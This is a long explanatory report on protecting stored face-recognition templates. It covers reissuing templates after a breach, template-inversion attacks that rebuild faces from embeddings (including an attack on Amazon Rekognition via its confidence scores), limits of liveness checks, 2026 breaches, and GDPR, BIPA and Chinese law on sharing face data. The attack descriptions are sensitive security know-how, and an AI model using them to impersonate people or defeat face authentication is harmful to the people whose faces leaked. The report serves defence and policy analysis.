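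3. Generate a new key, test it for any weaknesses known in that scheme, and store it somewhere the thief could not reach.
4. Confirm who Ana is in some other way, such as with an identity document, and capture her face again. If the gym relied on her old template for this, a thief who could already pass as Ana could enrol their own face in her place.
5. Protect the new embedding with the new key, store the result, and delete the photograph and the embedding.
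6. Check that the system accepts the old template against the new one no more often than it accepts a stranger's. Then delete the offline copy.

Last, the gym replays each member's old template against that member's new one and counts the acceptances. It then replays the old templates against other members' new ones to get a baseline. If strangers' templates pass once in 10,000 tries, a gym with 10,000 members should expect about one acceptance by chance in the first test, while ten would mean that some old templates still work.

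If 10,000 comparisons give a count of zero, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. The vendor should therefore also run this test before selling the system, on a large set of test faces with many pairs of keys.

### Why Ana has to come back

The gym deleted Ana's embedding when she enrolled, so it has nothing to apply the new key to. It could make a new template from the old one only by undoing the old transform. If the gym can do that with the old key, so can a thief who has the template and the key. If nobody can reverse the transform, the gym has to recapture everyone's face to replace their templates.

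Encrypted templates are an exception because whoever holds the secret key can decrypt them and re-encrypt them under a new key. Members don't have to return to enroll again, but the conversion exposes every embedding while it runs and doesn't help if the embeddings have already leaked.

Recapture is a nuisance for a large operator. Scanning 10,000 members again at two minutes each would take about 330 hours of staff time, and some members would not come back for months. The gym could instead archive everyone's embeddings or photographs and reissue all the templates overnight. But a thief who reached the archive would have data that no reissue can cancel, which is the risk that template protection was meant to remove.

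A less risky version is to encrypt each embedding at enrolment with a public key and keep the matching private key offline, for example in a safe. A thief who took over the gym's servers could then copy the archive but not read it. The gym would still have to trust whoever has access to the private key.

Reissuing from an archive also means that the old and new templates come from the same embedding, so an attacker who has both can use them together, as in the attacks on PolyProtect and fuzzy extractors described earlier.

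### What a reissue can and cannot restore

| What leaked | Does a reissue restore security in this application? | What about other applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Face image | No. The face in the image also matches the new template | No. The image works with any recognition network |
| Raw embedding | No. The thief can rebuild a face from it, or submit the embedding itself if the system accepts one | No. The rebuilt face often works there too |
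| Protected template alone | Yes, if nobody can undo the transform or guess the key | Not at risk if they use different keys |
| Key alone | Yes, if the operator changes the key and destroys all templates made with the old one before they leak too | Not at risk unless they share the key |
| Protected template with its key | Only if the transform resists inversion even with the key | The same condition applies |

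If the answer is yes, the thief can no longer use the old template to get in, but replacing it does not erase what they have already learned. With the old template and its key, they can still test photographs of likely members until Ana's matches, revealing that she is a member.

The third row also depends on the scheme. With PolyProtect, a thief who also had a photograph of Ana could find her key by trying every possible key, and the last row would then apply.

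### Rebuilding a face from a stolen embedding

The first two rows of the table have the same answers because an embedding contains enough information to rebuild a face. In an attack called template inversion, the attacker runs many public photographs through the recognition network to get pairs of faces and embeddings, then trains a second network to turn the embeddings back into faces. They then feed the stolen embedding to this second network.

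In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) assumed a thief who has an embedding and can submit pictures to the network that made it, but can't see inside that network. They trained their system to rebuild faces from embeddings, using 70,000 photographs and one graphics card. Small networks draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, another draws the skin, and a larger one combines these into a face of 128 by 128 pixels. The larger network receives the embedding again. When it didn't, the share of rebuilt faces that matched other photographs of the same person fell from 95.1% to 14.4%.

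They compared LBFTI with three earlier methods built on an existing face generator, StyleGAN3. One of these, *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025), first predicts details such as the shape of the eyes and nose from the embedding, then uses them to guide the generator. The next table shows how often a recognition system accepted the rebuilt faces at an FMR of 0.1%. The embeddings came from ArcFace, and the test photographs came from LFW, the collection of news pictures.

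| Method | ArcFace, original photograph | ArcFace, another photograph | ElasticFace, another photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-StyleGAN3 | 99.8% | 69.8% | 35.4% |
| MSE-StyleGAN3 | 98.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| CLIP-FTI | 99.2% | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| LBFTI | 99.9% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

The first column of results applies if the operator does nothing, since the rebuilt face only has to match the photograph that the stolen embedding came from. The second column is more relevant after a reissue, because Ana's template then comes from a new photograph. The third column applies if the operator also changes the recognition network, or if the thief tries the face at another company. Changing the network made almost no difference for LBFTI.

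The attack succeeded less often under other conditions. When the embeddings came from ElasticFace, systems using either ElasticFace or ArcFace accepted about 74% of LBFTI's faces against another photograph. On AgeDB, which has photographs of the same celebrities at very different ages, the acceptance rate for faces made from ArcFace embeddings fell to 33.0% in systems using ArcFace and 24.9% in those using ElasticFace. Large age gaps also make real photographs harder to match, so these lower rates don't mean that two thirds of people would be safe after a breach.

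#### When the thief does not know the network

A thief may steal a table of embeddings without knowing which network produced them. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed in *GMoE-FTI* that earlier inversion methods fail in this case. Methods trained on ArcFace embeddings produced faces from other kinds of embeddings that passed about 0.1% of the time at a false match rate of 0.1%, about as often as a random stranger's face would.

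Their own system learns from five networks, one from each of five families that arrange embeddings differently. A classifier estimates which family a stolen embedding resembles, and the system uses that estimate to blend the outputs of five converters. On the five networks it had trained with, 88% to 99% of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph and 41% to 57% matched another photograph of the same person. On six networks it had not trained with, the figures were 25% to 37% and 15% to 17%.

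An unknown network protects most people against this attack, but about one person in six would still be exposed after a reissue. A thief who later identified the network, or who could match a few hundred rows to known people and convert the embeddings to ArcFace embeddings, could probably succeed against many more people.

#### Rebuilt faces and a commercial service

Commercial services can be fooled as well, even at strict settings. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, attacked Amazon Rekognition, a face comparison service that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. They did not start from a stolen template, but estimated the embedding from the service's scores:

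1. They chose 100 faces whose embeddings, in an openly available ArcFace network, point along the directions in which faces vary most.
2. They compared each of these with the enrolled face and converted the confidence scores into cosine similarities.
3. They calculated which ArcFace embedding would best fit the 100 similarities. To correct for differences between ArcFace and Amazon's network, they used the service's scores for the 100 faces compared with one another.
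4. They turned this embedding into a picture with an inversion network.

The correction in step 3 covers 4,950 pairs of faces, but an attacker can collect the scores for those pairs in advance and reuse them for every victim.

At a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the service accepted 92.8% of the rebuilt faces on LFW and up to 96.9% on other collections. An earlier attack with the same number of queries succeeded only 0.33% of the time when Kim and colleagues repeated it. A thief with a stolen ArcFace embedding could skip the first three steps and start the fourth with the exact embedding instead of an estimate.

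Fewer rebuilt faces would probably pass after a reissue than these figures suggest, because the researchers compared each one with the same photograph they had enrolled. The faces also looked unlike their targets to a human eye, so a guard comparing one with Ana might notice the difference. LBFTI is designed to produce a closer likeness. In a survey by Shen and colleagues, 85% of participants found its faces more like the originals than those from the other methods, though this doesn't show that people would mistake them for the real person.

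Hiding the scores would stop outsiders from running the attack on Amazon's service, but not an insider who can read them. The choice of network may help more. One open network, trained to stay accurate at tighter thresholds, accepted 0.13% of the rebuilt faces at an FMR of one in a million, while others accepted 33% to 89%. But the attackers had not adapted their method to that network, and a thief who could query it for embeddings could train an inverter for it.

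### Why a new key does not shut out a thief with a face

If the thief can turn an old template back into an embedding, the operator can't usefully revoke the template. The new key changes how the system stores Ana's face, but the system still has to accept her face, so it will also accept a picture that is close enough to it.

A reissue can appear to work. Suppose, for example, that the gym protects embeddings by reordering their entries. The old key turns (x, y, z) into (z, x, y), so Ana's embedding a = (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes the template (0, 0.6, 0.8). A thief steals both the template and the key. The gym then switches to a key that turns (x, y, z) into (y, z, x) and enrols Ana again from b = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Her new template is (0.6, 0, 0.8).

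Comparing the old template with the new one gives

0 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the old template is rejected and passes the check in step 6. But the thief can undo the old key to recover a. If they submit it, or a face that produces something like it, the system applies the new key and gets (0.8, 0, 0.6). The score is now

0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

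and the door opens. Another key would not help, because any reordering gives the same 0.96.

Real inversion is less exact, but the LBFTI results suggest that it is often good enough. If the gym had lost 10,000 ArcFace embeddings similar in quality to those in LFW, and its matcher were set to an FMR of 0.1%, a thief who could submit pictures would still get in as about 9,500 members after the reissue. Once its key is stolen, a weak transform is little better than none, as the faces rebuilt from BioHashing templates showed.

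The operator should therefore add a second part to step 6, in which it attacks its own old templates using the old key, runs the recovered embeddings or faces through the new system, and measures what fraction pass. If that fraction is well above the FMR, it should treat the breach as a leak of raw embeddings. A reissue is still worthwhile then, because it stops the thief from replaying the old template. But the gym can no longer treat a matching face as proof that Ana is at the door, so it also needs to ask for something else, such as a card.

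### What liveness detection adds

Liveness detection tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. A depth camera can tell a face from a flat print or screen, and infrared light reflects differently off skin than off paper. Software can also look for the texture of a printed page or ask the person to turn their head. A thief with a rebuilt picture of Ana then has to make a convincing mask or video instead of holding up a printout at the gym's door.

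A liveness check limits the damage from a leaked face more than reissuing the template does, but repeated attempts weaken it. Suppose the rebuilt face matches Ana's template and the check catches 99% of fakes. One attempt has a 1% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over 100 attempts, the most NIST allows before a system must disable face login. A fake that fails once may well keep failing for the same reason, which would lower this figure, while a thief who learns from each failure would raise it.

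A thief may also be able to get more than a flat picture from a stolen template. Kim and colleagues list a method that reconstructs the face in three dimensions from an embedding, with a success rate of 96.4% at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% when the attacker knows the network's internal workings. The thief could then turn the reconstructed head on request.

Other attacks avoid the camera. Dai and colleagues assume the attacker can inject the rebuilt image straight into the recognition system, as someone might with software that imitates a phone's camera. Kim and colleagues also submitted their face images as files and did not test any liveness check. A trusted camera that signs its output would stop injection, but a service that accepts uploaded photographs can't rely on such a camera or on liveness detection.

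Liveness detection also does not protect privacy. A thief can compare a rebuilt face with photographs on social media, or use it to search another stolen database, without going near a camera. The gym's check protects only the gym, so the face taken from its server may still work at the pharmacy if the pharmacy has no check.

### How many replacements PolyProtect can make

A scheme that resists inversion also needs enough keys for repeated replacements. PolyProtect has about 1.08 trillion keys (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 120), but most are weak. If about one key in 443 resists inversion, as in the 2026 tests with iResNet100 at overlap 3, about 2.4 billion usable keys remain for each person. Reversing the sign of all five coefficients produces the exact opposite template, which an attacker could recognise as easily as an identical one. This halves the number of usable keys to about 1.2 billion.

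However, Ana could not have close to a billion unlinkable templates. With ordinary random keys, the term with exponent 1 dominates, and it can be in only five positions, so by her sixth template at least two must have it in the same position. Those two will usually be very similar or nearly opposite. Selected keys may allow more distinct templates, but in the 2026 tests the templates they produced were no less linkable on average.

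The number of possible keys is only an upper limit on how many mutually unlinkable templates a system can produce from one face. A buyer should therefore ask how many the vendor has actually produced. ISO/IEC 30136 describes this as template diversity. Properly randomised encryption doesn't have this problem.

### Two breaches in 2026

Two breaches reported in August and September 2026 belong in the first row of the table because the exposed data included pictures. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* (2026) describes an exposed 450-gigabyte database from ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service. A researcher found more than nine million user images in it, including faces and profile photos.

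The other breach was at IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks customers' identity documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. On 1 September, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a dark web service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences. The site's author, Brian Krebs, found his own licence there. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives if he could look for theirs, and found nine. All nine people had travelled on or near the dates their licences were scanned. Several had rented cars from Hertz, which IDScan.net named as a client.

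IDScan confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September. Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, reports that the company later told Illinois authorities that the hackers had access from 1 April to 2 September and that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. The company did not explain how it reached this estimate, and it had not seen the full set of stolen data. The estimate would fit the sellers' figure of 153 million licences only if each person had been scanned at least ten times on average. This shows how hard the first step of the procedure can be.

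The face data consisted of images. Krebs's record contained six files, showing the front and back of his licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. The sellers said they would display customers' photographs where available, but not every record had pictures. The company's description of the data, as Whittaker quotes it, lists names, dates of birth and document numbers but not photographs, and none of these accounts mentions face templates.

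Replacing templates would therefore not have helped. If Ana's licence were among the scans, the gym could give her a new template and the state could give her a new licence number, but the portrait would still match her face. A thief could run the portrait through any recognition network to look for her in other databases. They could also use it to make a fake selfie for a lender that compares selfies with licence photographs, and only the lender's liveness check and camera security could stop them. The infrared files wouldn't help the thief get past a phone's face unlock, because they show a printed card and not a living face.

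The company responded with measures against other kinds of harm. It restricted access to its data interfaces and shut some down. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that it also offered free credit monitoring and identity protection. Credit monitoring can alert Ana if someone borrows money in her name, but not if someone uses her portrait to find out where she lives now. Larry Baldwin, a security researcher whose own licence was on sale, told KrebsOnSecurity that this could endanger people who have fled domestic violence or entered witness protection, because they can't change their appearance enough to fool current face matching software.

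## Legal limits on passing face data to third parties

An operator that holds the key to its templates can still share the data, sell it or let a vendor reuse it, unless a contract or law prevents it.

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that comes from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural features and allows or confirms their unique identification. Ana's embedding meets this definition, but a photograph doesn't until someone processes it in this way. Article 9 bans companies from using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, and for a shop the only realistic exception is usually the customer's explicit consent.

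Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. It applies to private companies and, unusually for the United States, lets individuals sue them. Its definition of a biometric identifier includes a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs (reproduced in The IT Law Wiki). Companies have argued that this also excludes scans made from photographs, but a federal judge rejected the argument in *Rivera v. Google* (2017), and others have agreed.

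China's internet regulator and police ministry issued measures on face recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. They add to the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021, which treats biometric data as sensitive and often requires "separate consent". Separate consent means that a customer has to agree to the specific use, not just to general terms.

### One pharmacy under three laws

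Suppose the pharmacy's loyalty scheme now recognises customers by face, and the pharmacy sends their templates to a cloud vendor. The vendor then wants to train its own model on them, and later to sell other shops a shared watchlist of suspected shoplifters.

| Step | GDPR | BIPA | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor stores templates for the pharmacy | Lawful under a processing contract, if customers explicitly consented to face recognition | Lawful with a written release and consent to the disclosure | Lawful with separate consent to send the data off the device |
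| The vendor trains its own model | Needs a new legal basis, in practice explicit consent | Needs a written release for this purpose, and the ban on profiting may still apply | Needs separate consent |
| The vendor sells a watchlist | Unlawful unless a specific law permits it | Unlawful even with consent | Unlawful without separate consent, and possibly a crime |
| Main penalties | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus compensation | $1,000 or $5,000 per person, or actual losses if higher | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, plus compensation |

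#### Storing templates in the cloud

Under the GDPR, the pharmacy is the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is a processor, which may act only on the pharmacy's documented instructions. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors. Ana has to consent to the face recognition, but the pharmacy doesn't need a second consent to hire the vendor.

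The pharmacy is liable for the scheme as a whole. The vendor is liable if it breaks the rules for processors, such as those on security, or ignores the pharmacy's instructions. If both are responsible for the same harm, Ana can claim the full amount from either.

BIPA has no general exemption for processors. The Illinois statute requires a company to tell a person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to obtain a written release, before it collects a template. The pharmacy also needs Ana's consent to disclose her template to the vendor. Since BIPA covers a company that "otherwise obtains" biometric data, the vendor needs a release too, and the pharmacy's form should name the vendor. A federal court applied this rule to a supplier of fingerprint time clocks in *Figueroa v. Kronos* (2020).

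Under the Chinese measures, face data must stay in the recognition device, and the operator may not send it out over the internet unless the person gives separate consent or another law allows it. The pharmacy must also assess the risks beforehand and offer another way to use the scheme if one would work as well. Once it stores the faces of 100,000 people, it must register with the authorities. PIPL lets it entrust the data to a vendor for an agreed purpose, and the vendor may process it only for that purpose. If customers suffer harm, the pharmacy must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

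#### Training the vendor's own model

The vendor would be pursuing its own purpose, so it would be a controller under the GDPR. It would need its own legal basis for using the data, and the pharmacy would need a legal basis for sharing it. Ana gave her face to collect loyalty points, and the principle of purpose limitation stops companies from reusing data for an incompatible purpose. If the vendor trained in secret, it would itself be liable. The pharmacy might share the blame if it had chosen or supervised the vendor badly.

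The vendor could argue that Article 9 doesn't apply because training doesn't identify anyone, but this argument is weak because the pharmacy made the templates to recognise people. Even if it succeeded, the GDPR's rules for ordinary personal data would still apply.

In Illinois, the vendor would need a written release that mentions training. It would also be subject to BIPA's rule that no company may "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" biometric data. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2021), a federal judge in Washington state read this rule as covering deals that give others access to biometric data in return for something of value. On that reading, a vendor that sold only the trained model might not break the rule. That could change if buyers could extract templates from the model, as they might from a classifier that holds a list of weights for each customer.

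The Chinese measures exempt research and algorithm training, so the local storage rule would not apply here. PIPL would still require the pharmacy to tell Ana who was receiving her data and why, and to obtain her separate consent.

#### Selling a shared watchlist

A suspected shoplifter is unlikely to consent to being on a watchlist. If there is no consent, the GDPR requires an EU or national law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and it further restricts the use of data about criminal offences. Spain's regulator applied these rules strictly in 2021, when the supermarket chain Mercadona paid a €2.5 million fine for using face recognition to spot people whom courts had barred from its shops. The vendor of a watchlist and each shop that uses it could be liable as controllers.

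Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, has been more permissive. Its regulator investigated Facewatch, which runs a shared watchlist for shops. After Facewatch agreed to changes, including a focus on repeat offenders and serious offences, the regulator concluded in 2023 that the company had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime.

Consent would not help the vendor in Illinois because, in PocketLaw's copy of the act, the rule on disclosure has exceptions but the rule on sale has none. Even if the vendor described its product as alerts rather than templates, its customers would still be paying to have faces compared with other people's biometric data. The vendor would be liable for the sale, and the pharmacy for any disclosure that made the sale possible without the pharmacy customers' consent.

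Under PIPL, shops may use images from cameras in public places only for public security unless the person gives separate consent. A watchlist for a single shop might qualify as public security, but a watchlist that the vendor sells as a product would be much harder to defend. Illegally selling personal information is also a crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

### What the 2024 change to BIPA does to damages

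In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates BIPA each time it scans the same person without proper consent. The restaurant chain estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. State lawmakers reversed this rule in August 2024, as Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains.

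A person can now recover damages only once for repeated collection by the same method. Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* puts those damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one. If the pharmacy negligently scanned 10,000 customers 100 times each, its maximum damages for collection would fall from $1 billion to $10 million.

Several trial courts ruled that the new limit did not apply to lawsuits already under way, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The federal appeals court for the region reversed them on 1 April 2026 in *Clay v. Union Pacific*. The Illinois Supreme Court has the final say on Illinois law, so it could still disagree.

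The limit may protect a company less if it shares data widely, because the amendment combines repeated transfers into one recovery when they go to "the same recipient". If the vendor sent Ana's template to 20 shops without her consent, she could argue for 20 recoveries.

### The changes pending in Europe

On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed their position on changing the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The changes are not yet law. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations will follow.

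The proposed exception for verification would cover templates under the person's "sole control". The member states have drafted a definition of that phrase in the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026). The person must be able to decide when and how the operator uses the data, and the operator must be technically unable to read the biometric data in decrypted form or use it for anything except the comparison. As under the Commission's wording, the person would normally have to hold either the template or its key.

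The draft also directs operators to prefer non-biometric methods where possible. Denmark objected to the added conditions, commenting in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) that there is "not much simplification left".

A separate proposal concerns AI training. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act proposals could rewire GDPR, water down tech regulations* warned that the Commission's original version would make it easier for companies to reuse images to train face recognition models. That concern is reasonable for ordinary photographs, for which companies could rely on "legitimate interest" instead of consent. The concern is weaker for the vendor's templates, because the exception for sensitive data covers only data that ends up in a training set incidentally. The May draft rules out this exception where the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose. A vendor training a face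 model on templates needs them, so it would still have to find another exception, such as explicit consent.

The member states would also relax breach reporting. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that companies would have to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. An operator that lost protected templates but not the keys might decide that the risk was not high and tell no one. If the protection scheme later turned out to be weak, customers would have lost the chance to react.

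### Whether a protected template still counts

A protected template is still personal data for the operator that holds the key, so the operator cannot sell it freely under the GDPR. The regulation treats data as pseudonymised if someone needs additional information to connect it to a person, and such data is still personal for whoever has that information. The pharmacy has the key to Ana's template, and it keeps the template so that it can recognise her and find her account, which is identification.

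The case is stronger for a recipient without the key. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a transfer by the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The board had sent comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors to a consultancy, with codes in place of names, and only the board could match the codes to people. The court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal for everyone who receives it. It also held that the board should have told the commenters about the consultancy, because the board could identify them. So even if the vendor could not identify anyone, the pharmacy would still have duties to Ana.

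The shareholders' codes revealed less than many protected templates do. The consultancy could not compute a stranger's code from a photograph, whereas anyone who has a transformed template, its key and the software can test public portraits against it. That gives them an obvious way to identify people, so the template is probably personal data in their hands. A recipient who has a properly encrypted template but not the key cannot run this test, so the template may well not be personal data in their hands. But if the pharmacy attached Ana's purchases and date of birth, those details might identify her anyway.

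The Commission wanted to write its reading of the judgment into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Europe's data protection authorities strongly opposed this. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, they feared that companies would design structures to escape the law while people's data remained exposed. The member states kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but added an article on pseudonymised data. KIberblick explains that under this article, such data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the person, but becomes personal again if the third party passes it to someone who can.

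In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys asked what happens when a vendor works on an operator's behalf but can't identify anyone. The member states' position is that processors, as such vendors are called, always remain subject to the GDPR. The pharmacy's cloud host would therefore still have GDPR duties even if the templates were encrypted.

A protected template may also be *biometric* data. A vendor can argue that it isn't, because a random-looking string describes no physical feature, but the GDPR's definition depends on whether the data allows or confirms identification, which is the purpose of a template. Whatever it stores, the pharmacy processes biometric data, because its camera captures Ana's face and computes a fresh embedding at each visit.

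BIPA covers information based on a biometric identifier and used to identify someone, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". This wording seems to include protected templates. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that some face data falls outside BIPA. Facebook had computed "face signatures" for everyone in uploaded photographs, including people without accounts, and compared them with its users' templates. The court accepted Meta's evidence that a signature could not identify a non-user. A protected template that a shop uses to recognise a customer identifies someone, so *Zellmer* would not help the pharmacy much. It might help a buyer that held encrypted templates without the key.

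Chinese law exempts only anonymised information, which nobody can link to a person or restore. A working template can't meet that test for the operator that uses it.

Protection still helps an operator meet the GDPR's security duties, and the operator may not have to tell customers about a breach if encryption prevents the thief from understanding the stolen data.

### Templates built from public photographs

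None of this protects Ana from a company that never deals with the pharmacy. It can download her portrait, compute an embedding and build its own database. Clearview AI, a New York company, did this with more than 30 billion photographs from the internet, according to the Dutch regulator in 2024. It sells searches of them mainly to police.

The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public". The EDPB says this exception does not cover face templates, because someone who publishes a photograph has not published a biometric template. In Europe, Clearview mainly argued that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Regulators replied that the law also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU.

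| Where | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and Greece, 2022 | Fines of €20 million each and orders to delete data | Not enforced as of October 2025, according to the privacy group noyb |
| France, 2022 | Fine of €20 million and an order to delete data | Clearview did not show that it had complied, so the regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | Fine of €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations | Clearview called the decision unenforceable, but did not file an objection and so could not appeal |
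| United Kingdom, 2022 | Fine of £7.5 million and an order to delete data | A tribunal cancelled both in 2023; a higher one ruled in October 2025 that the law did apply and sent the case back |
| Australia, 2021 | Order to stop collecting and to delete data | The regulator announced in 2024 that it would take no further action |

The EU fines against Clearview add up to about €96 million. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria because regulators had found no way to collect the fines from the company, which had no assets in Europe. Regulators have had more success against local users of the service. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using it.

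American plaintiffs could sue Clearview directly. In 2022, the company settled a BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to stop serving anyone in Illinois, including the police. In March 2025, a federal judge approved the settlement of a separate class action. Clearview had too little money to pay conventional damages, so the people affected received a claim on 23% of the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, which gives them a financial interest in its growth. Neither settlement includes a finding that Clearview broke the law.

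Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The pharmacy's vendor would probably break this rule too if it harvested every face from its clients' security cameras to enlarge its database.

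According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover searching for images of a particular person, or scraping images to train a model that generates fictitious faces. The ban also does not solve the problem of collecting a fine from a company outside Europe.

### The 2026 suits against Meta and Ring

A company may not need to scrape photographs if its users have already uploaded them. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs accuse Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs for a face recognition system intended for its smart glasses. The allegation has not been proven. Meta could try the argument that succeeded in *Zellmer*, that numbers computed from a face are not biometric data unless they can identify the person. That argument would be harder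 to make about a system meant to recognise people, and inversion attacks have since shown how much of a face an embedding can reveal.

Meta has settled similar disputes before, agreeing to pay $650 million in an Illinois class action over photo tagging and $1.4 billion to Texas in 2024. It did not admit wrongdoing in either case.

The other suit concerns Familiar Faces, a feature that lets owners of Ring doorbells put names to regular visitors. A visitor or passer-by has no contract with Ring and may not know that the camera recognises faces. Amazon, which owns Ring, has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026). Amazon argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that the system processed their own faces, and that they can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did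 not authorise.

The first argument rests on a real gap in the plaintiffs' evidence, but the gap is hard for them to fill because someone who walks past a doorbell can't tell whether it computed a template, and the company usually has the records that would show this. The second argument is stronger outside Illinois, because few states let individuals sue under a biometric privacy law. Texas, for example, leaves enforcement to its attorney general. When Ring launched Familiar Faces in December 2025, it did not offer the feature in Illinois or Texas, which suggests that these laws can influence a company's decisions before anyone goes to court.

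## Systems that must recognise the same person across enrolments

Some operators need to know whether two enrolments belong to the same person, which is what unlinkable templates are designed to hide. For example, an aid agency wants to give each person one ration, and a visa office wants to detect an applicant who has already applied under another name.

### How unlinkable templates hide a duplicate

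Suppose an aid programme protects faces by reordering the entries of each embedding, with a new key for every registration. Sam registers on Monday with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). His key turns (x, y, z) into (z, x, y), so the programme stores (0, 0.6, 0.8). On Thursday he registers at another desk under a different name. His embedding is now (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a key that turns (x, y, z) into (x, z, y) gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Comparing the two templates gives

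0 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

With a threshold of 0.7, the programme counts one person as two and issues two rations. If both desks had used Monday's key, the second template would have been (0, 0.8, 0.6) and the score 0.96.

Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues measured the same effect with PolyProtect in an October 2026 study. When every photograph had its own random key, about 90% of same-person pairs failed to match. When everyone shared one random key, the system missed about as few pairs as with unprotected embeddings. The roughly 10% that still matched under separate keys probably had keys that happened to put exponent 1 in the same position, with coefficients of the same sign.

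The programme could still catch Sam at the second desk if it held everyone's keys and tried each one on his new embedding. But it can't do this if people carry their keys on cards, or if the desks work offline and merge their lists later.

### Three ways to choose one key for everyone

Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues want to find duplicates among templates that are already stored, as part of a project on aid distribution. They therefore replaced personal keys with one key for the whole system. A weak personal key exposes one person, whereas a weak system key exposes everybody, so they looked for single keys that resist inversion for all faces. They tried three methods:

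1. Select keys for individual people, as in their May study, and apply one of those keys to everyone.
2. Run the same selection on lists of random numbers instead of faces, and use one of the keys that pass.
3. Record which coefficients go with which exponents in the keys from the second method, then assemble a new key from five of these pairs.

They tested ten keys per method on each of the six pairings of two networks with three face collections, at overlap 3. The attacker knew the key and used the solver from the May study. The ranges below cover all six pairings.

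| How they chose the system key | Successful inversions at an FMR of 0.1% | Successful inversions at an FMR of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.3–100% | 89.7–100% |
| From keys selected for individuals | 0.5–3.4% | 0–0.2% |
| By selection on random numbers | 0.1–1.1% | 0% |
| Assembled from good pairs | 2.1–10.1% | 0.1–1.1% |

Selecting keys on random numbers worked best, and it needs no faces, so an agency could choose its key before anyone registers. Assembled keys did worse, probably because nobody had tested them as a whole. In every key that passed, the coefficient for exponent 1 is very small and the one for exponent 2 is large.

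The solver attacks one template at a time. A neural network that learns to undo the transform would need to be trained only once to attack everyone enrolled under a system key, but Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues did not test one.

### Whether a duplicate check would be accurate enough

The October study shows that system keys can protect templates, but it does not show that they allow duplicates to be found reliably. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues measured ordinary recognition and found selected system keys slightly less accurate than selected personal keys, which were less accurate than random ones. They leave the duplicate check to future work and say it will need better accuracy. They plan to try selecting keys less strictly, adding fingerprints, or combining PolyProtect with another scheme.

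A duplicate check needs a much lower false match rate (FMR) than access control at a door. For *Janus*, EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues (2023) worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on a system for detecting double registration. They calculate that at an FMR of 0.01%, a newcomer has a 63% chance of falsely matching at least one of 10,000 registered people, which could leave an honest person without food.

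Their target is a chance of one in 10,000, which requires an FMR of about one in 100 million. They propose to reach it by requiring four fingerprints or two irises to match. Combining matches helps less with faces, because a person has only one and a lookalike in one photograph will often be a lookalike in the next.

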